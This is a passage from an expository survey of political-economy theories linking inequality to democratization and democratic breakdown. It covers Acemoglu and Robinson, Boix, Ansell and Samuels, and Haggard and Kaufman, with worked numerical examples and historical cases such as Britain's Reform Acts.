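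The elite would lose least by offering higher wages or transfers while keeping control of the government. But the crowds will go home, and if the threat has gone by next year, the elite will have no reason to keep paying. Citizens know this, so they doubt any promise about next year, even if the people making it are sincere. This is the commitment problem at the centre of the theory. The elite can solve it by giving most citizens the vote, which lets the people who want the transfer choose next year's tax.

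The Chartists, a British working-class movement of the 1830s and 1840s, campaigned for votes for all men. Acemoglu and Robinson cite one of them, J. R. Stephens, who said universal suffrage meant the working man's right to a good coat, hat, roof and dinner. A crowd strong enough to win the vote could have demanded these things directly, but it could not have counted on getting them again after it dispersed.

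In the country where the richest tenth has 60% of income, if mean income is 100, a poor person has 44 without redistribution and 60 in a democracy. Suppose the elite promises the tax a democracy would levy, and citizens think there is an even chance that it will keep its word. The promise is then worth 52 on average. A revolution that destroyed half the country's income and left the poor to divide the rest would give them 56 each. Citizens would therefore prefer revolution to the promise, but they would prefer democracy to both. If they trusted the elite completely, the promise would be worth as much as democracy, and nobody would need to change the constitution.

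A concession can also make matters worse for the regime. In an earlier model that Acemoglu and Robinson summarise, citizens do not know how strong the regime is, so they may take a concession as a sign that it cannot fight, and press on to revolution.

Acemoglu and Robinson find the same reasoning in statements by politicians who extended the vote. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Most of the new voters were middle class, and the workers who had supported the bill got very little from it. An elite facing a coalition may therefore need to give the vote only to those members without whom the others would not be a threat.

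Democracy is not a perfect commitment either, since the rich can try to overthrow it. But Acemoglu and Robinson think democracy is much harder to reverse than a transfer. Once people have the vote, they build parties and trade unions and will fight to keep them. The majority may also gain more control over the army.

### Repression and middling inequality

The rich may also use force. Repression destroys property, interrupts work and may bring foreign sanctions, and if it fails the rich may lose everything. In the simplest version of the model, repression always succeeds but costs the rich a fixed fraction of their income, so they choose it over democracy if they would lose a larger fraction to taxes. If repression costs a third of their income, a rich tenth with 30% of all income would accept democracy, because they would lose only 16% of their income to taxes, while a rich tenth with 60%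 would choose repression, because they would lose 49%.

Inequality therefore gives citizens more reason to demand democracy and the elite more reason to refuse it. Revolution becomes attractive to the poor only when the rich's share of income exceeds the share that revolution would destroy. In a fairly equal country, the poor already receive most of the income, so a revolution would destroy more than they could seize. In a very unequal country, the poor have plenty to gain, but the elite would rather pay for repression than for transfers. Democratization is most likely at intermediate levels of inequality.

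Suppose, as before, that a revolution would destroy half of all income and that citizens see a 50% chance that the elite will keep its promises. Suppose also that repression would cost the rich half their income. With these made-up numbers, the model gives the following outcomes.

| Share of income going to the rich tenth | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to 50% | Citizens pose no serious threat, and the rich concede nothing |
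| 50% to 56% | The rich buy off the citizens with transfers and keep power |
| 56% to 61% | The rich grant the vote |
| Above 61% | The rich use repression |

Democracy emerges here only within a narrow range of inequality, and small changes can eliminate that range. If repression cost the rich only 40% of their income, they would never grant the vote at any level of inequality.

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that Singapore has faced little pressure for democracy because it is relatively equal, that Britain and Argentina democratized at middling levels of inequality, and that white South Africans relied on repression because they had so much to lose from democracy. But South Africa held its first democratic election in 1994, when it was still one of the most unequal countries in the world. Either the costs of democracy or its alternatives must have changed, or something outside the model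 must have mattered. International isolation in the 1980s had made repression more expensive.

The theory is hard to test because it predicts that democratization peaks at some level of inequality, but not what that level is. A country with a Gini of 0.45 could be on either side of the peak, depending on how disciplined its army is and how well its workers are organised. If researchers find no overall link between inequality and democratization, the two effects may have cancelled out, or inequality may not matter much.

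### Coups against unequal democracies

Once a country is democratic, the rich lack *de jure* power and must wait for their chance. An economic or political crisis may bring the army over to their side. Voters can try to prevent a coup by offering lower taxes, but they face the same commitment problem the elite once faced. When the officers return to their barracks, the majority will want to raise taxes again. The rich may therefore insist on taking back control of the government, even if voters would agree to everything they ask for today.

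A coup also has a cost, which the rich have to weigh against many years of taxes. Suppose it would cost them a full year's income and end the tax they pay under democracy. In the country where the richest tenth has 60% of income, the coup would pay for itself in a little over two years. Where the richest tenth has 30%, it would take more than six, and the new regime might fall before then. This calculation ignores interest and the risk that the coup fails.

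Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, had already concluded that very unequal societies may swing between dictatorship and democracy, because the poor have good reason to threaten revolution in one crisis and the rich have good reason to back a coup in the next. Argentina, for example, changed regime repeatedly during the twentieth century. Their 2006 book describes four paths a country may follow, depending on its level of inequality. At the lowest levels it stays authoritarian because few people demand change, and at somewhat higher levels it becomes a lasting democracy. At still higher levels it democratizes but suffers coups, and at the highest levels the elite prevents democracy by force.

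A large middle class can make democracy safer for the rich without reducing their share of income. In a hypothetical society of 100 people with a mean income of 100, ten rich people earn 600 each, 41 middle-income people earn 80 each, and 49 poor people earn a little under 15 each. The rich still have 60% of the income. But the median voter now earns 80 and wants a tax of only 20%, so the rich lose 17% of their income instead of the 49% they lose in the two-group society. The rich therefore have less reason to want a coup, even though the poor are much poorer.

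This is an economic version of Aristotle's claim about moderation. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest it may help explain why Costa Rica and Colombia, with their many small coffee growers, had more stable democracies than El Salvador and Guatemala. They also point out that middle-class people have led many of the movements that forced elites to share power.

### Boix and the wealth that can leave

*Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), by the political scientist Carles Boix, starts from the same conflict over taxes but makes a simpler prediction. Haggard and Kaufman compare the two theories in *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012). They explain that, for Boix, greater inequality increases both the demands of the poor and the authoritarian leanings of the wealthy, and the second effect is stronger. He therefore predicts that as inequality rises, dictatorships become steadily less likely to democratize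 and democracies steadily less likely to last.

The two theories therefore agree about very unequal countries and disagree about fairly equal ones. Boix expects the rich in an equal dictatorship to accept democracy readily, because voters would take little from them. Acemoglu and Robinson expect the rich to stay in power, because they would make even a small concession only under a serious threat, and nobody has enough reason to force them out. South Korea and Taiwan had fairly equal incomes and remained authoritarian until the late 1980s, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect, but both countries then democratized.

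Boix puts more weight on the kind of property that the rich own. If they can move their capital abroad, high taxes will drive it out and leave voters with less to share, so voters will settle for lower taxes. Landowners cannot move their fields, so they have more reason to resist democracy than bankers with the same income. Boix expects democracy to have the best chance where inequality is low and capital is mobile.

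The tax example can show how large this effect might be. Suppose the rich can move their income abroad, but lose 20% of it by doing so. Voters will then avoid any tax that would cost the rich more than 20% of their income. If the richest tenth receives 60% of all income, the tax falls from 56% to about 23%, and the loss to the rich falls by more than half. Repression that would cost them a third of their income is then no longer worthwhile, because they would lose less under the tax.

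But each poor person also now ends up with less in a democracy, about 55 instead of 60, which is slightly below the 56 that the revolution in the earlier example would have provided. If revolution still provided 56, mobile capital could make the rich willing to grant democracy and the poor unwilling to settle for it. But people who can move their money out of a tax collector's reach can often move it out of a revolution's reach too, so the poor would also have less to gain from revolt.

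Acemoglu and Robinson agree that land is easier to tax than capital, and they give two more reasons why landowners are likely to oppose democracy. Unrest damages factories and trade, which need people to cooperate, more than it damages estates. Landowners are also more likely to depend on forced labour, which a democracy would probably abolish. The second reason recalls Barrington Moore's account of the Prussian Junkers.

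Trade can help or hurt the prospects for democracy, depending on what a country has in abundance. In a poor country with many workers and little capital, opening up to trade tends to raise wages relative to profits. This narrows the gap between rich and poor, so the rich have less to lose from democracy. Before the First World War, however, trade raised the returns to land in Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, that would have made their landed elites richer, more dependent on land and less willing to democratize.

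### What the poor have to want and be able to do

All these models assume that the poor want redistribution and will vote for it. The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. *Inequality and the Size of Government* (Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro, 2017) notes that the data often contradict the prediction that more unequal countries have larger governments. *Democratization and the Conditional Dynamics of Income Distribution* (Dorsch and Maarek, 2016) found that democratization had no effect on income inequality on average. It reduced inequality in very unequal autocracies, the cases most important to the theory, but increased it in relatively equal ones.

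Acemoglu and Robinson reply that simple comparisons between countries can mislead. Sweden is equal today partly because its governments spent seventy years redistributing income, so a large welfare state and low inequality appear together even if inequality originally created the demand for redistribution. This defence is reasonable, but it does not supply the missing evidence. The rich may also fear taxes that voters would never have imposed, in which case the danger to democracy would depend on what the rich believe about the poor.

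Voters may care more about religion or ethnicity than about income. In another of Acemoglu and Robinson's models, the larger of two identity groups taxes everyone and pays the proceeds only to its own members. If the group's poor members make up more than half of the population, they choose the tax. Otherwise, the group's rich members have the deciding votes. In that case, a wider gap between rich and poor inside the group lowers the tax, which is the opposite of the usual prediction.

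The poor must also be able to act together. A revolution would benefit all poor people, including those who stayed at home, so each person has a reason to let others take the risks. Haggard and Kaufman criticise both Boix's theory and Acemoglu and Robinson's for being vague about how the poor overcome this problem. Boix argues that they organise through unions and parties, and that a shock may reveal that the regime is weak. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that greater inequality raises the reward for taking part.

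Extreme inequality may also deprive the poor of the means to organise. Acemoglu and Robinson note that landowners in Guatemala used forced labour until 1945, and that South Africa's apartheid government restricted where black people could live and work and banned opponents from political activity. People in these countries had strong reasons to revolt but few ways to coordinate. If this is common, very unequal dictatorships may survive because the poor cannot challenge them, and the elite may seldom have to choose between repressing the poor and giving them the vote.

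Even an organised majority needs some way to hurt the elite. Strikes work if the rich depend on the strikers' labour, and riots work if the army is unreliable. A government that pays loyal soldiers out of oil revenue has less to fear from either. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite concedes nothing without a credible threat, however unequal the country is. But Haggard and Kaufman found conflict over distribution in only a little over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. Many elites evidently gave up power for other reasons.

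Finally, the poor must outnumber the rich. Suppose the rich are 60 of every 100 people and receive 90% of the income, so that each earns 150 and each poor person earns 25. The Gini is 0.30, but the median voter is now rich and would choose a tax of zero if everyone received the same transfer. If transfers could go only to the rich, the majority would choose a tax of 10%, which would take 2.5 from each poor person.

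## Newly rich groups without political power as founders of democracy

Many rich people under dictatorships have no control over the state, and they fear the ruler more than they fear the poor. In the models of redistribution, by contrast, the rich already control the state and fear what poor voters would do with it. In *Inequality and Democratisation* (2010), the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels built a theory of democratization around wealthy outgroups, which are groups that have grown rich but have no share in political power. They argue that such groups demand representation to protect their property from the government. They expanded the theory in a book of almost the same title, *Inequality and Democratization* (2014).

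They explain in the book's *Preface* that the project began with Brazil. It was one of the most unequal countries in the world, and it democratized just when its inequality peaked. Neither Boix's theory nor Acemoglu and Robinson's predicts this.

### Protection from the state

A government strong enough to enforce contracts and punish thieves is also strong enough to take its subjects' property. The economist Mancur Olson, whom Ansell and Samuels quote, argued that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers had ever respected property rights throughout. A ruler or ruling elite can promise to stop taking from newly rich groups such as merchants, but those groups cannot enforce the promise. This commitment problem resembles the one in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, where the elite cannot bind itself to keep paying the poor.

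As the outgroup grows richer, it has more to lose from seizure and more money to spend on resisting it. If it succeeds, poorer people may benefit too. In the University of Oxford interview *A Review of Inequality and Democratization*, Ansell said that dictatorships have long squeezed the poor through tribute and salt taxes, so the poor also gain when arbitrary seizure becomes rarer.

The formal model has three groups. A small landed elite controls the government, a somewhat larger bourgeoisie gets most of the income from industry, and the masses get little from either land or industry. Under dictatorship, the elite takes a share of everyone else's income and spends nothing on public goods. Under "partial democracy", the bourgeoisie has political rights but the masses do not. The bourgeoisie taxes everyone, including the elite, at one rate and spends the money on public goods. The model assumes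 that the bourgeoisie values these goods at least as much as the elite does.

The elite moves first and can grant partial democracy. If it refuses, the bourgeoisie decides whether to rebel. A rebellion harms both sides, and the bourgeoisie's chance of winning rises with its income relative to the elite's. If it wins, it introduces partial democracy. If it loses, the dictatorship continues.

### Why land and income point in opposite directions

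A made-up society of 100 people shows why the source of inequality matters in this model. It has four landowners, 16 members of the bourgeoisie and 80 other people. Land yields 100 a year, of which the landowners get 40 and everyone else shares the rest equally. Industry yields 20, and the bourgeoisie gets 70% of that. Inequality could rise because the landowners acquire more land or because industry grows.

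| | Landowners' total income | Bourgeoisie's total income | Masses' total income | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 24 | 56 | 0.38 |
| Landowners' share of land rises to 46% | 46 | 23 | 51 | 0.43 |
| Industry grows tenfold | 40 | 150 | 110 | 0.43 |

The Gini rises by the same amount whether landowners have bought up land or industry has grown. But the bourgeoisie has half the landowners' income in the first case and nearly four times their income in the second.

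Suppose the dictatorship takes 30% of other people's income, a bourgeois government would tax everyone at 10%, and the bourgeoisie's chance of winning a rebellion equals its share of the two groups' combined income. This ignores the value of public goods. If the landowners have bought up land, a rebellion has a one in three chance of saving the bourgeoisie 4.6, which is worth 1.5 on average. If industry has grown, it has a 79% chance of saving 30, which is worth about 24. A bourgeoisie that would lose 5 in the fighting would therefore rebel only if industry had grown.

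The landowners then decide whether to concede. If they do, they keep 36 after tax. If they fight, they have a 21% chance of keeping power and an income of 118, including what they take from everyone else, and a 79% chance of ending up with 36. That averages 53, so they will concede only if the fighting would cost them more than about 17. Industrial growth makes defeat more likely, but it also makes power more lucrative, and in this example the two effects almost cancel out. Ansell and Samuels acknowledge that the lost revenue gives the elite a reason to resist, but they think the risk of defeat, the lower taxes a rich bourgeoisie would want and the benefits of public goods usually outweigh that reason.

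The theory depends on an unfamiliar reading of the Gini coefficient. In a rich democracy, a low Gini usually goes with a large middle class, but in a poor country it may mean that nearly everyone is poor. Ansell and Samuels compare China in 1880, which had an estimated Gini of 0.24, to the United Kingdom in 1867, which had one of 0.51. About 2% of China's people were middle or upper class. Britain had a large urban middle class, and the growing gap between it and the poor raised the country's Gini.

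The "middle class" in such countries is therefore well above the middle of the income distribution. Its members earn between two and ten times the average and belong to the top quarter or tenth, as Gilas (2016) explains in *Democratización, desigualdad y redistribución*, a review of the book. They resemble Barrington Moore's bourgeoisie more than Aristotle's citizens of moderate means.

In Ansell and Samuels's model, industrial growth increases inequality only if industrial income is distributed unequally enough compared with land, and they assume that it is. If factory wages rose quickly, a wealthy outgroup could grow while the Gini fell, so national inequality figures would not show its growth.

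### Statistical tests

To test the theory over a long period, Ansell and Samuels used François Bourguignon and Christian Morrisson's estimates of income inequality. In the working-paper version of the article, these tests cover 53 countries between 1850 and 1993. Other tests use a broader dataset of more than 120 countries between 1955 and 2004.

Their measure of rural inequality multiplies the share of farmland outside family farms by the share of people outside cities. If family farms cover 40% of the land and 30% of people live in cities, the score is 0.6 times 0.7, or 0.42. They wanted to capture how many people worked on land that their families did not own. But the formula also gives more urban countries lower scores. If family farms cover 10% of the land, the score is 0.81 in a country where 10% of people live in cities and 0.36 where 60% do. Some of the apparent effect of land inequality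 may therefore be due to urbanisation, although the tests adjust for average income and education.

With the long-run data and a yes-or-no measure of democracy, they estimated the chance that an average dictatorship would democratize in a given year:

| Rural inequality | Gini 0.30 | Gini 0.45 | Gini 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.21) | 3.4% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Middling (0.58) | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
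| High (0.92) | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.7% |

If the yearly chances stayed constant for a decade, the country in the top right corner would have a 73% chance of democratizing during it, and the one in the bottom left would have about a 3% chance.

The results weaken under stricter comparisons. When Ansell and Samuels compared each country only with itself at other times and allowed for a gradual trend, both kinds of inequality still had statistically significant effects. When they also removed whatever was common to all countries in a given year, the effects kept their direction but could easily have arisen by chance. That test used only 35 countries because it drops those whose democratic status never changed. In the data for 1955 to 2004, the test that classed countries as either democratic or not gave weak support for the effect of income inequality and found no significant effect of land inequality,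 though tests using a 21-point scale of democracy were more favourable.

They also tested Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that democratization is most likely at middling inequality. In the long-run data, the estimated chance of democratization rose until the Gini reached about 0.53, well above the average of 0.46 for dictatorships. A curve with a peak fitted the data no better than a steady rise. Above 0.53, the estimates are too imprecise to show whether democratization becomes more or less likely, so these tests cannot rule out that extreme inequality blocks it.

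*Assessing the Relationship between Inequality and Democratization*, a chapter of the 2014 book, uses income data for 1820–1992 and for 1955–2004. It reports the same contrast between land inequality and income inequality across several measures of democracy.

The historical data are a serious weakness. Only fifteen countries in the long-run collection have their own income figures. The rest share figures with at least one other country, often one with a similar economy. Ansell and Samuels also filled in missing years by drawing straight lines between known values. They argue that such errors make estimates less precise but do not bias them, and they obtained similar results using only the post-war years. That defence works if the errors are unrelated to politics. But countries that share figures do not provide independent evidence, so the 53 countries provide less evidence than 53 independent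 cases would.

Even Britain's figures require a lot of reconstruction. Allen (2018) estimated the incomes of six social classes in England and Wales from tables for just five years: 1688, 1759, 1798, 1846 and 1867.

There is even less evidence on wealth, and it is less favourable to the theory. *How Does Wealth Shape Societies?* (Ansell, Cansunar and Markgraf 2019), a preliminary conference paper, found that democratization was less likely when the richest people's share of wealth was growing, but that the level of that share made no difference. This evidence is weak because the paper had data on top wealth shares for only about nine countries. Still, it is a reason not to assume that growing concentration of wealth has the same effect as growing income inequality.

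### Britain from 1815 to 1928

Landowners dominated both houses of the British Parliament in 1815. That year they passed the Corn Law, which banned imports of wheat for sale until the price at home reached 80 shillings a quarter (eight bushels). The law kept rents and bread prices up, and manufacturers complained that foreigners who could not sell grain to Britain could not buy its goods. Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and Sheffield had no members of parliament of their own, while Old Sarum, which had almost no inhabitants, had two.

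In January 1830 Thomas Attwood, a Birmingham banker, founded a political union that brought employers and workers together to demand reform. The House of Lords rejected a reform bill in October 1831, and crowds rioted in Bristol, Nottingham and Derby. When the Duke of Wellington tried to replace the reforming government in May 1832, campaigners urged people to exchange their banknotes for gold. People withdrew more than a million pounds from the Bank of England within days. The Duke failed to form a government, and the Lords let the bill through after the king agreed to create enough new lords to pass it.

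The run on the Bank shows how people could use their own money to apply political pressure. But many of the rioters were too poor to gain a vote from the bill, so the crisis also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which the elite concedes to prevent a revolution. It may have taken both rich allies and angry crowds to frighten the Lords.

Parliament extended the vote in stages:

| Year | Who gained the vote | Main conditions | Voters afterwards |
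|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Middle-class men in towns, better-off tenants in the counties | Town property worth £10 a year, or a county tenancy at £50 a year | About one man in five in England and Wales |
| 1867 | Many working men in towns | A year's residence and payment of local rates, or lodgings worth £10 a year | About one man in three in England and Wales |
| 1884 | Many farm workers and miners in the counties | Much the same as in towns | About six men in ten in the United Kingdom |
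| 1918 | Nearly all other men over 21, most women over 30 | A property test for most women, which a husband's property could satisfy | Nearly all men, most women over 30 |
| 1928 | The remaining women over 21 | The same as for men | Nearly all adults |

The terms of the 1832 Reform Act fit Ansell and Samuels's theory well. Parliament made the vote depend on property, gave seats to the industrial towns and, for the first time, restricted the vote by statute to men. Landowners still held most of the seats, and they kept the Corn Law. Manufacturers in the Anti-Corn Law League, founded in Manchester, encouraged supporters to buy small plots of land that would qualify them to vote in the counties. Sir Robert Peel's government repealed the law in 1846.

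The reformed Parliament also redistributed less to the poor. In 1834 it passed a Poor Law intended to confine relief for able-bodied people to workhouses, and spending on relief fell sharply over the next few years. The first reform therefore gave landowners little reason to fear that a wider franchise would mean larger transfers.

Fear of seizure is harder to find in Britain. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast, on whom Ansell and Samuels draw, argued that Parliament made property much safer from the crown after the revolution of 1688. British manufacturers in 1832 had little reason to expect the king to confiscate their mills. But they paid taxes and tariffs that other people had designed, so the theory fits Britain only if "expropriation" includes unfavourable economic policy. Ansell and Samuels allow for this by treating what the elite takes as either a tax rate or a chance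 of outright seizure.

The 1867 reform fits less well, even though it is their own example. The new voters were mainly working men with secure homes, and few were newly rich. Benjamin Disraeli, who led the minority government in the Commons, accepted amendments that gave the vote to far more of them than his bill first proposed. In the Oxford interview, Ansell answers a general version of this objection by saying that working-class people in most countries earn well above the median and sometimes more than the mean. That may explain why the new voters had something to protect, but party competition seems to better explain why they got the vote in 1867.

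### Votes for property owners and votes for everyone

Ansell and Samuels's results suggest that the theory explains limited suffrage better than mass democracy. When they divided regimes into dictatorships, partial democracies and full democracies, a rise in the Gini from 0.30 to 0.55 increased a dictatorship's yearly chance of becoming a partial democracy by about 13 percentage points, but its chance of moving directly to full democracy by only 0.1 points. Neither land inequality nor income inequality had a clear effect on whether partial democracies became full ones. Land and incomes were both very unequal in nineteenth-century Britain. Gilas notes that, according to the book, such a country can expect only a partial democracy or a dictatorship that holds competitive elections.

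They do explain why a bourgeoisie might accept votes for everyone. It may need the masses as allies, and an alliance makes victory more likely and less costly but leads to higher taxes. In the earlier example of a society where industry has grown, if rebelling alone now cost the bourgeoisie 15, its expected gain would be about 9. If an alliance cost it 3, had a 95% chance of success and led to a tax of 20%, its expected gain would be about 11. The bourgeoisie would then choose the alliance, even though it would rather rule alone. It would not want the alliance if the masses planned to tax it as heavily as the dictator did.

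This reasoning requires the rich to believe that mass democracy will not cost them much, and some evidence supports that belief. *Inequality and Democratization* reports that democratization in unequal countries has led to less redistribution, and that democracy's main supporters under authoritarian rule have been high-income people who oppose redistribution. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, found some evidence that inequality tends to rise after democratization where the economy has already industrialised, land is unequal and the gap between the middle class and the poor is small.

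The poor may also matter more than the basic model implies, since it treats them as politically inactive unless the bourgeoisie recruits them. *Landowners and Democracy* points out that civil conflict in the countryside became more common from the 1960s and put pressure on landowners who had previously refused to make concessions. Where the rural poor posed this threat themselves, a country with very unequal land ownership could democratize without a powerful bourgeoisie.

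### When the newly rich accept dictatorship

Rising groups have also supported authoritarian governments, or at least lived comfortably under them, as businessmen did in the German Empire. Brazilian business leaders and middle-class marchers welcomed the military coup of 1964, partly because they feared the left. The Chinese Communist Party opened its membership to private entrepreneurs in 2002, so some of the newly rich could seek protection inside the regime.

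Ansell and Samuels could reply that such protection is unreliable, because a dictator can take back a favour. In 2003, the Russian authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos and then the country's richest man. The following year they auctioned off Yukos's main production business, which ended up with a state oil company. Other rich Russians had good reason to fear for their property, but they did not unite to demand democracy. Most sought favour with the government or moved money abroad. A wealthy outgroup evidently needs a way to act together as well as a reason to be afraid, and a ruler who can punish its members one at a time may prevent them from uniting.

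Being able to leave can also weaken the demand for representation among the rich. Boix argued that mobile capital helps democracy because voters cannot tax it heavily. In the Oxford interview, Ansell notes that dictators cannot easily seize it either. A rich family with a house in London has less need of a parliament at home. He adds that mobile capital makes power less profitable for the dictator, so its overall effect could be to help or harm democracy.

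National income statistics cannot show which of these responses is most common, because they do not record the politics of the people getting richer. The Gini coefficient could rise by the same amount whether a ruler's relatives win state contracts or independent manufacturers find new markets. In Ansell and Samuels's theory, only the manufacturers would have a reason to want a different kind of government.

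## Evidence on transitions and coups in the twentieth century

Unlike national income figures, case histories can show who pressed for a change of regime and what they wanted. Haggard and Kaufman compiled one for every transition to democracy and every democratic breakdown between 1980 and 2000. They took their cases from two standard lists. The first classifies countries as democracies or dictatorships using an updated version of Przeworski's rule. The second, Polity IV, scores countries from −10 to 10, and Haggard and Kaufman counted those scoring 6 or higher as democratic.

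### Who forced dictators out

Haggard and Kaufman classed a transition as a case of distributive conflict if it met two conditions. Poorer people, or the parties and unions that represented them, had to mobilise over economic grievances and threaten the rulers' hold on power. The rulers then had to give way, apparently because repression had become too damaging to them. These rules favoured the theories of Boix and of Acemoglu and Robinson, because a transition could still count if the protesters also had other grievances or if better-off people joined them.

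Even so, only 36 of the 65 transitions on the first list (55%) and 33 of the 57 on the second (58%) qualified. The role of the poor was doubtful in many of these. In Niger, for example, the military ruler gave up power after protests by a union of 39,000 civil servants and a students' union that represented about 6% of the school-age population. Both opposed spending cuts demanded by the International Monetary Fund, but neither spoke for the poor. In the Baltic states, people wanted national independence at least as much as a different distribution of income. Counting all the doubtful cases as not qualifying lowers the share to about 30% on either list.

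The remaining transitions had various causes. American troops removed Panama's military ruler in 1989. In the same year, the second in command in Paraguay overthrew the dictator, hoping to keep the ruling party in office. In Mexico, the main challenge came from business leaders and a conservative party that wanted less redistribution. This is closer to Ansell and Samuels's theory of wealthy outgroups than to a revolt of the poor.

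Some of these classifications are open to dispute. Haggard and Kaufman count Poland as a case of distributive conflict, but Houle (2016), in *Inequality, Economic Development, and Democratization*, points out that the Solidarity movement, though based in the industrial working class, wanted to replace communism with capitalism, which later increased inequality. Houle also argues that inequality can matter without open conflict, because the rulers of a fairly equal country may give up power quietly when they have little to lose. Case histories would probably miss this effect.

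Transitions occurred at every level of inequality. When Haggard and Kaufman ranked developing countries by the Gini coefficient or by capital's share of manufacturing income, the most unequal third accounted for 29% of transitions. When they ranked them by land ownership, that third accounted for 34%. The next table uses the first list to show how many transitions at each level involved distributive conflict.

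| Developing countries | Ranked by capital's share | Ranked by Gini | Ranked by land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most unequal third | 57% | 75% | 60% |
| Middle third | 67% | 53% | 69% |
| Most equal third | 44% | 45% | 52% |

Distributive conflict was least common in the most equal countries, as the theories suggest. But in most of the transitions in the top row, elites gave way, although the theories predict that elites in very unequal countries will use force when the poor challenge them.

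These figures do not show how often very unequal dictatorships survived, because Haggard and Kaufman studied only countries where the regime changed. For example, if the most unequal third of countries contained half of all dictatorships but produced only 29% of the transitions, its dictatorships would have democratized at about two fifths of the rate of the others. To find the actual rate, researchers also have to count the years without a transition.

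### How democracies broke down

In the models of redistribution, democracy ends when the rich, or soldiers acting for them, overthrow a government that taxes the rich heavily or is about to. Haggard and Kaufman found four such cases among the 19 breakdowns on the first list: Bolivia and Turkey in 1980, Burundi in 1996 and Fiji in 2000. Three others were populist, with challengers who promised more redistribution than the elected government had delivered. The remaining 12 had little to do with conflict between rich and poor. On the Polity list, 8 of the 20 breakdowns fitted the models, two were populist and ten were neither.

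Bolivia is one of the closest matches. Militant miners' unions had been in severe conflict with conservative political and business groups since a long dictatorship collapsed in 1978. Hernán Siles, a left-wing candidate, won the 1980 election, and on 17 July a right-wing military faction under General Luis García Meza overthrew the acting president. Working-class protests helped to end military rule two years later, but the conflict continued to threaten the new democracy. It subsided only in 1985, when an elected government repressed the unions and pushed through a harsh economic programme. Bolivian democracy became safer after the government weakened the organisations that were demanding redistribution.

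Thailand's coup of 1991 had different causes. The officers who led it resented their own commanders and the elected assembly's attempts to control military spending. Income inequality had risen during the 1980s, but left-wing parties were marginal, and the politicians whom the officers removed had close ties to provincial business. Haggard and Kaufman found no sign that anyone staged the coup to prevent redistribution or to speed it up. The coup provoked mass opposition, including from groups that represented the poor, which helped restore democracy the following year.

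Ghana is one of the populist cases. Jerry Rawlings seized power in 1981 with support from unions, left-wing movements and militant students, while the elected government faced strikes over back pay. He gave radical organisations seats on his ruling council, but later adopted market reforms.

Most of these democracies were weak before they fell. Income per head averaged $980 in the year of the breakdown, and the economies were shrinking by an average of 1.6%. Thirteen of the 19 had experienced at least one other coup in the previous ten years. Eight had scored below 6 on the Polity scale the year before, too low to count as democracies by that standard. Haggard and Kaufman suggest that inequality may still have contributed indirectly, by slowing growth and weakening the state. The main danger would then be poverty and a disorderly army, and a coup could happen even if the rich did not fear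 taxation.

### Inequality and survival

Statistical studies can include the countries and years in which nothing changed. Houle (2009), in *Inequality and Democracy*, found that between 1960 and 2000 inequality had no net effect on whether dictatorships democratized, but made democracies more likely to break down. He found neither the steady decline in democratization that Boix predicted as inequality rose nor the peak at middling inequality that Acemoglu and Robinson predicted.

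Houle thinks the two results differ because, under a dictatorship, inequality's effects on the demands of the poor and the resistance of the rich may cancel out. In his view, Acemoglu and Robinson obtain a peak only because they assume that repression costs the elite the same at every level of inequality. He also objects that their theory and Boix's apply only to transitions driven by pressure from below and neglect how hard it is for the poor to organise.

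These objections are all weaker once a country is democratic. The rich lose more from redistribution in a more unequal democracy, and a coup requires far fewer people than a mass movement. One could reply that the poor would also lose more from a coup in an unequal country, and so might resist it harder. Houle's conclusion is therefore most convincing where the poor cannot stop the army.

Houle measured inequality by capital's share of income in manufacturing. If a factory's output is worth 100 more than the materials that went into it, and 40 of this is paid in wages, the owners receive the other 60 and the capital share is 60%. This measure suits theories about owners and workers, and industrial surveys cover many countries that have few reliable surveys of household income. But it leaves out farming, services and informal work, which is how most people in poor countries make a living.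 It also counts a manager's salary and a cleaner's wage together as labor income, so it would not show a widening gap between them.

Haggard and Kaufman repeated Houle's test with other measures of inequality. They found that the Gini coefficient also predicted democratic breakdown, both for the whole period and for 1980 to 2000, but land inequality did not. Their case histories from the same two decades include few coups against redistribution. If both findings are right, inequality endangered democracy mostly for reasons other than the conflict over redistribution described in the models.

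Houle later qualified his finding about democratization. In data on almost all dictatorships between 1960 and 2007, he found that inequality made democratization more likely in middle-income countries but less likely in rich ones, with the dividing line at an income of about $8,000 per head. He found no clear relationship in most poor countries. Below $400 the relationship appeared to be positive, but Burundi, in 2005, was the only country that poor to have democratized.

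He explains this partly by the strength of the state. The poorest states may be unable to collect enough tax to redistribute anything, so neither the rich nor the poor have much to gain or lose from a change of regime. In rich dictatorships, the government can usually put down a revolt. A middle-income state may be able to tax but less able to repress, so the poor could gain from redistribution and have a chance of winning it. This could also explain why Houle's earlier study found no overall effect, since a positive effect in some countries may have offset a negative one in others.

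### National income

Przeworski, Michael Alvarez, José Antonio Cheibub and Fernando Limongi found that the survival of democracy depends heavily on average income. In a 1996 article covering 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, they estimated that a democracy's expected life was about eight and a half years if income per head was below $1,000, and about a century if it was between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy had fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975. Their book *Democracy and Development* (2000) presents the full evidence. They argued that dictatorships did not become more likely to democratize just because they grew richer.

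Przeworski's explanation is that people value each extra dollar less as they grow richer, but fear the physical danger of dictatorship just as much. Election losers in a rich country will therefore tolerate taxes that might provoke a rebellion in a poor one. In his model, inequality narrows the range of taxes that both rich and poor will accept.

The group's direct evidence on inequality was limited because figures existed for only some of the countries. In the 1996 article, democracies had an expected lifespan of about 84 years where income inequality was falling and about 22 years where it was rising. If the yearly risk of a democracy ending is constant, it is about 1.2% in the first group and 4.5% in the second. The result concerns the direction of change, so it does not show that a democracy with high but stable inequality is in danger.

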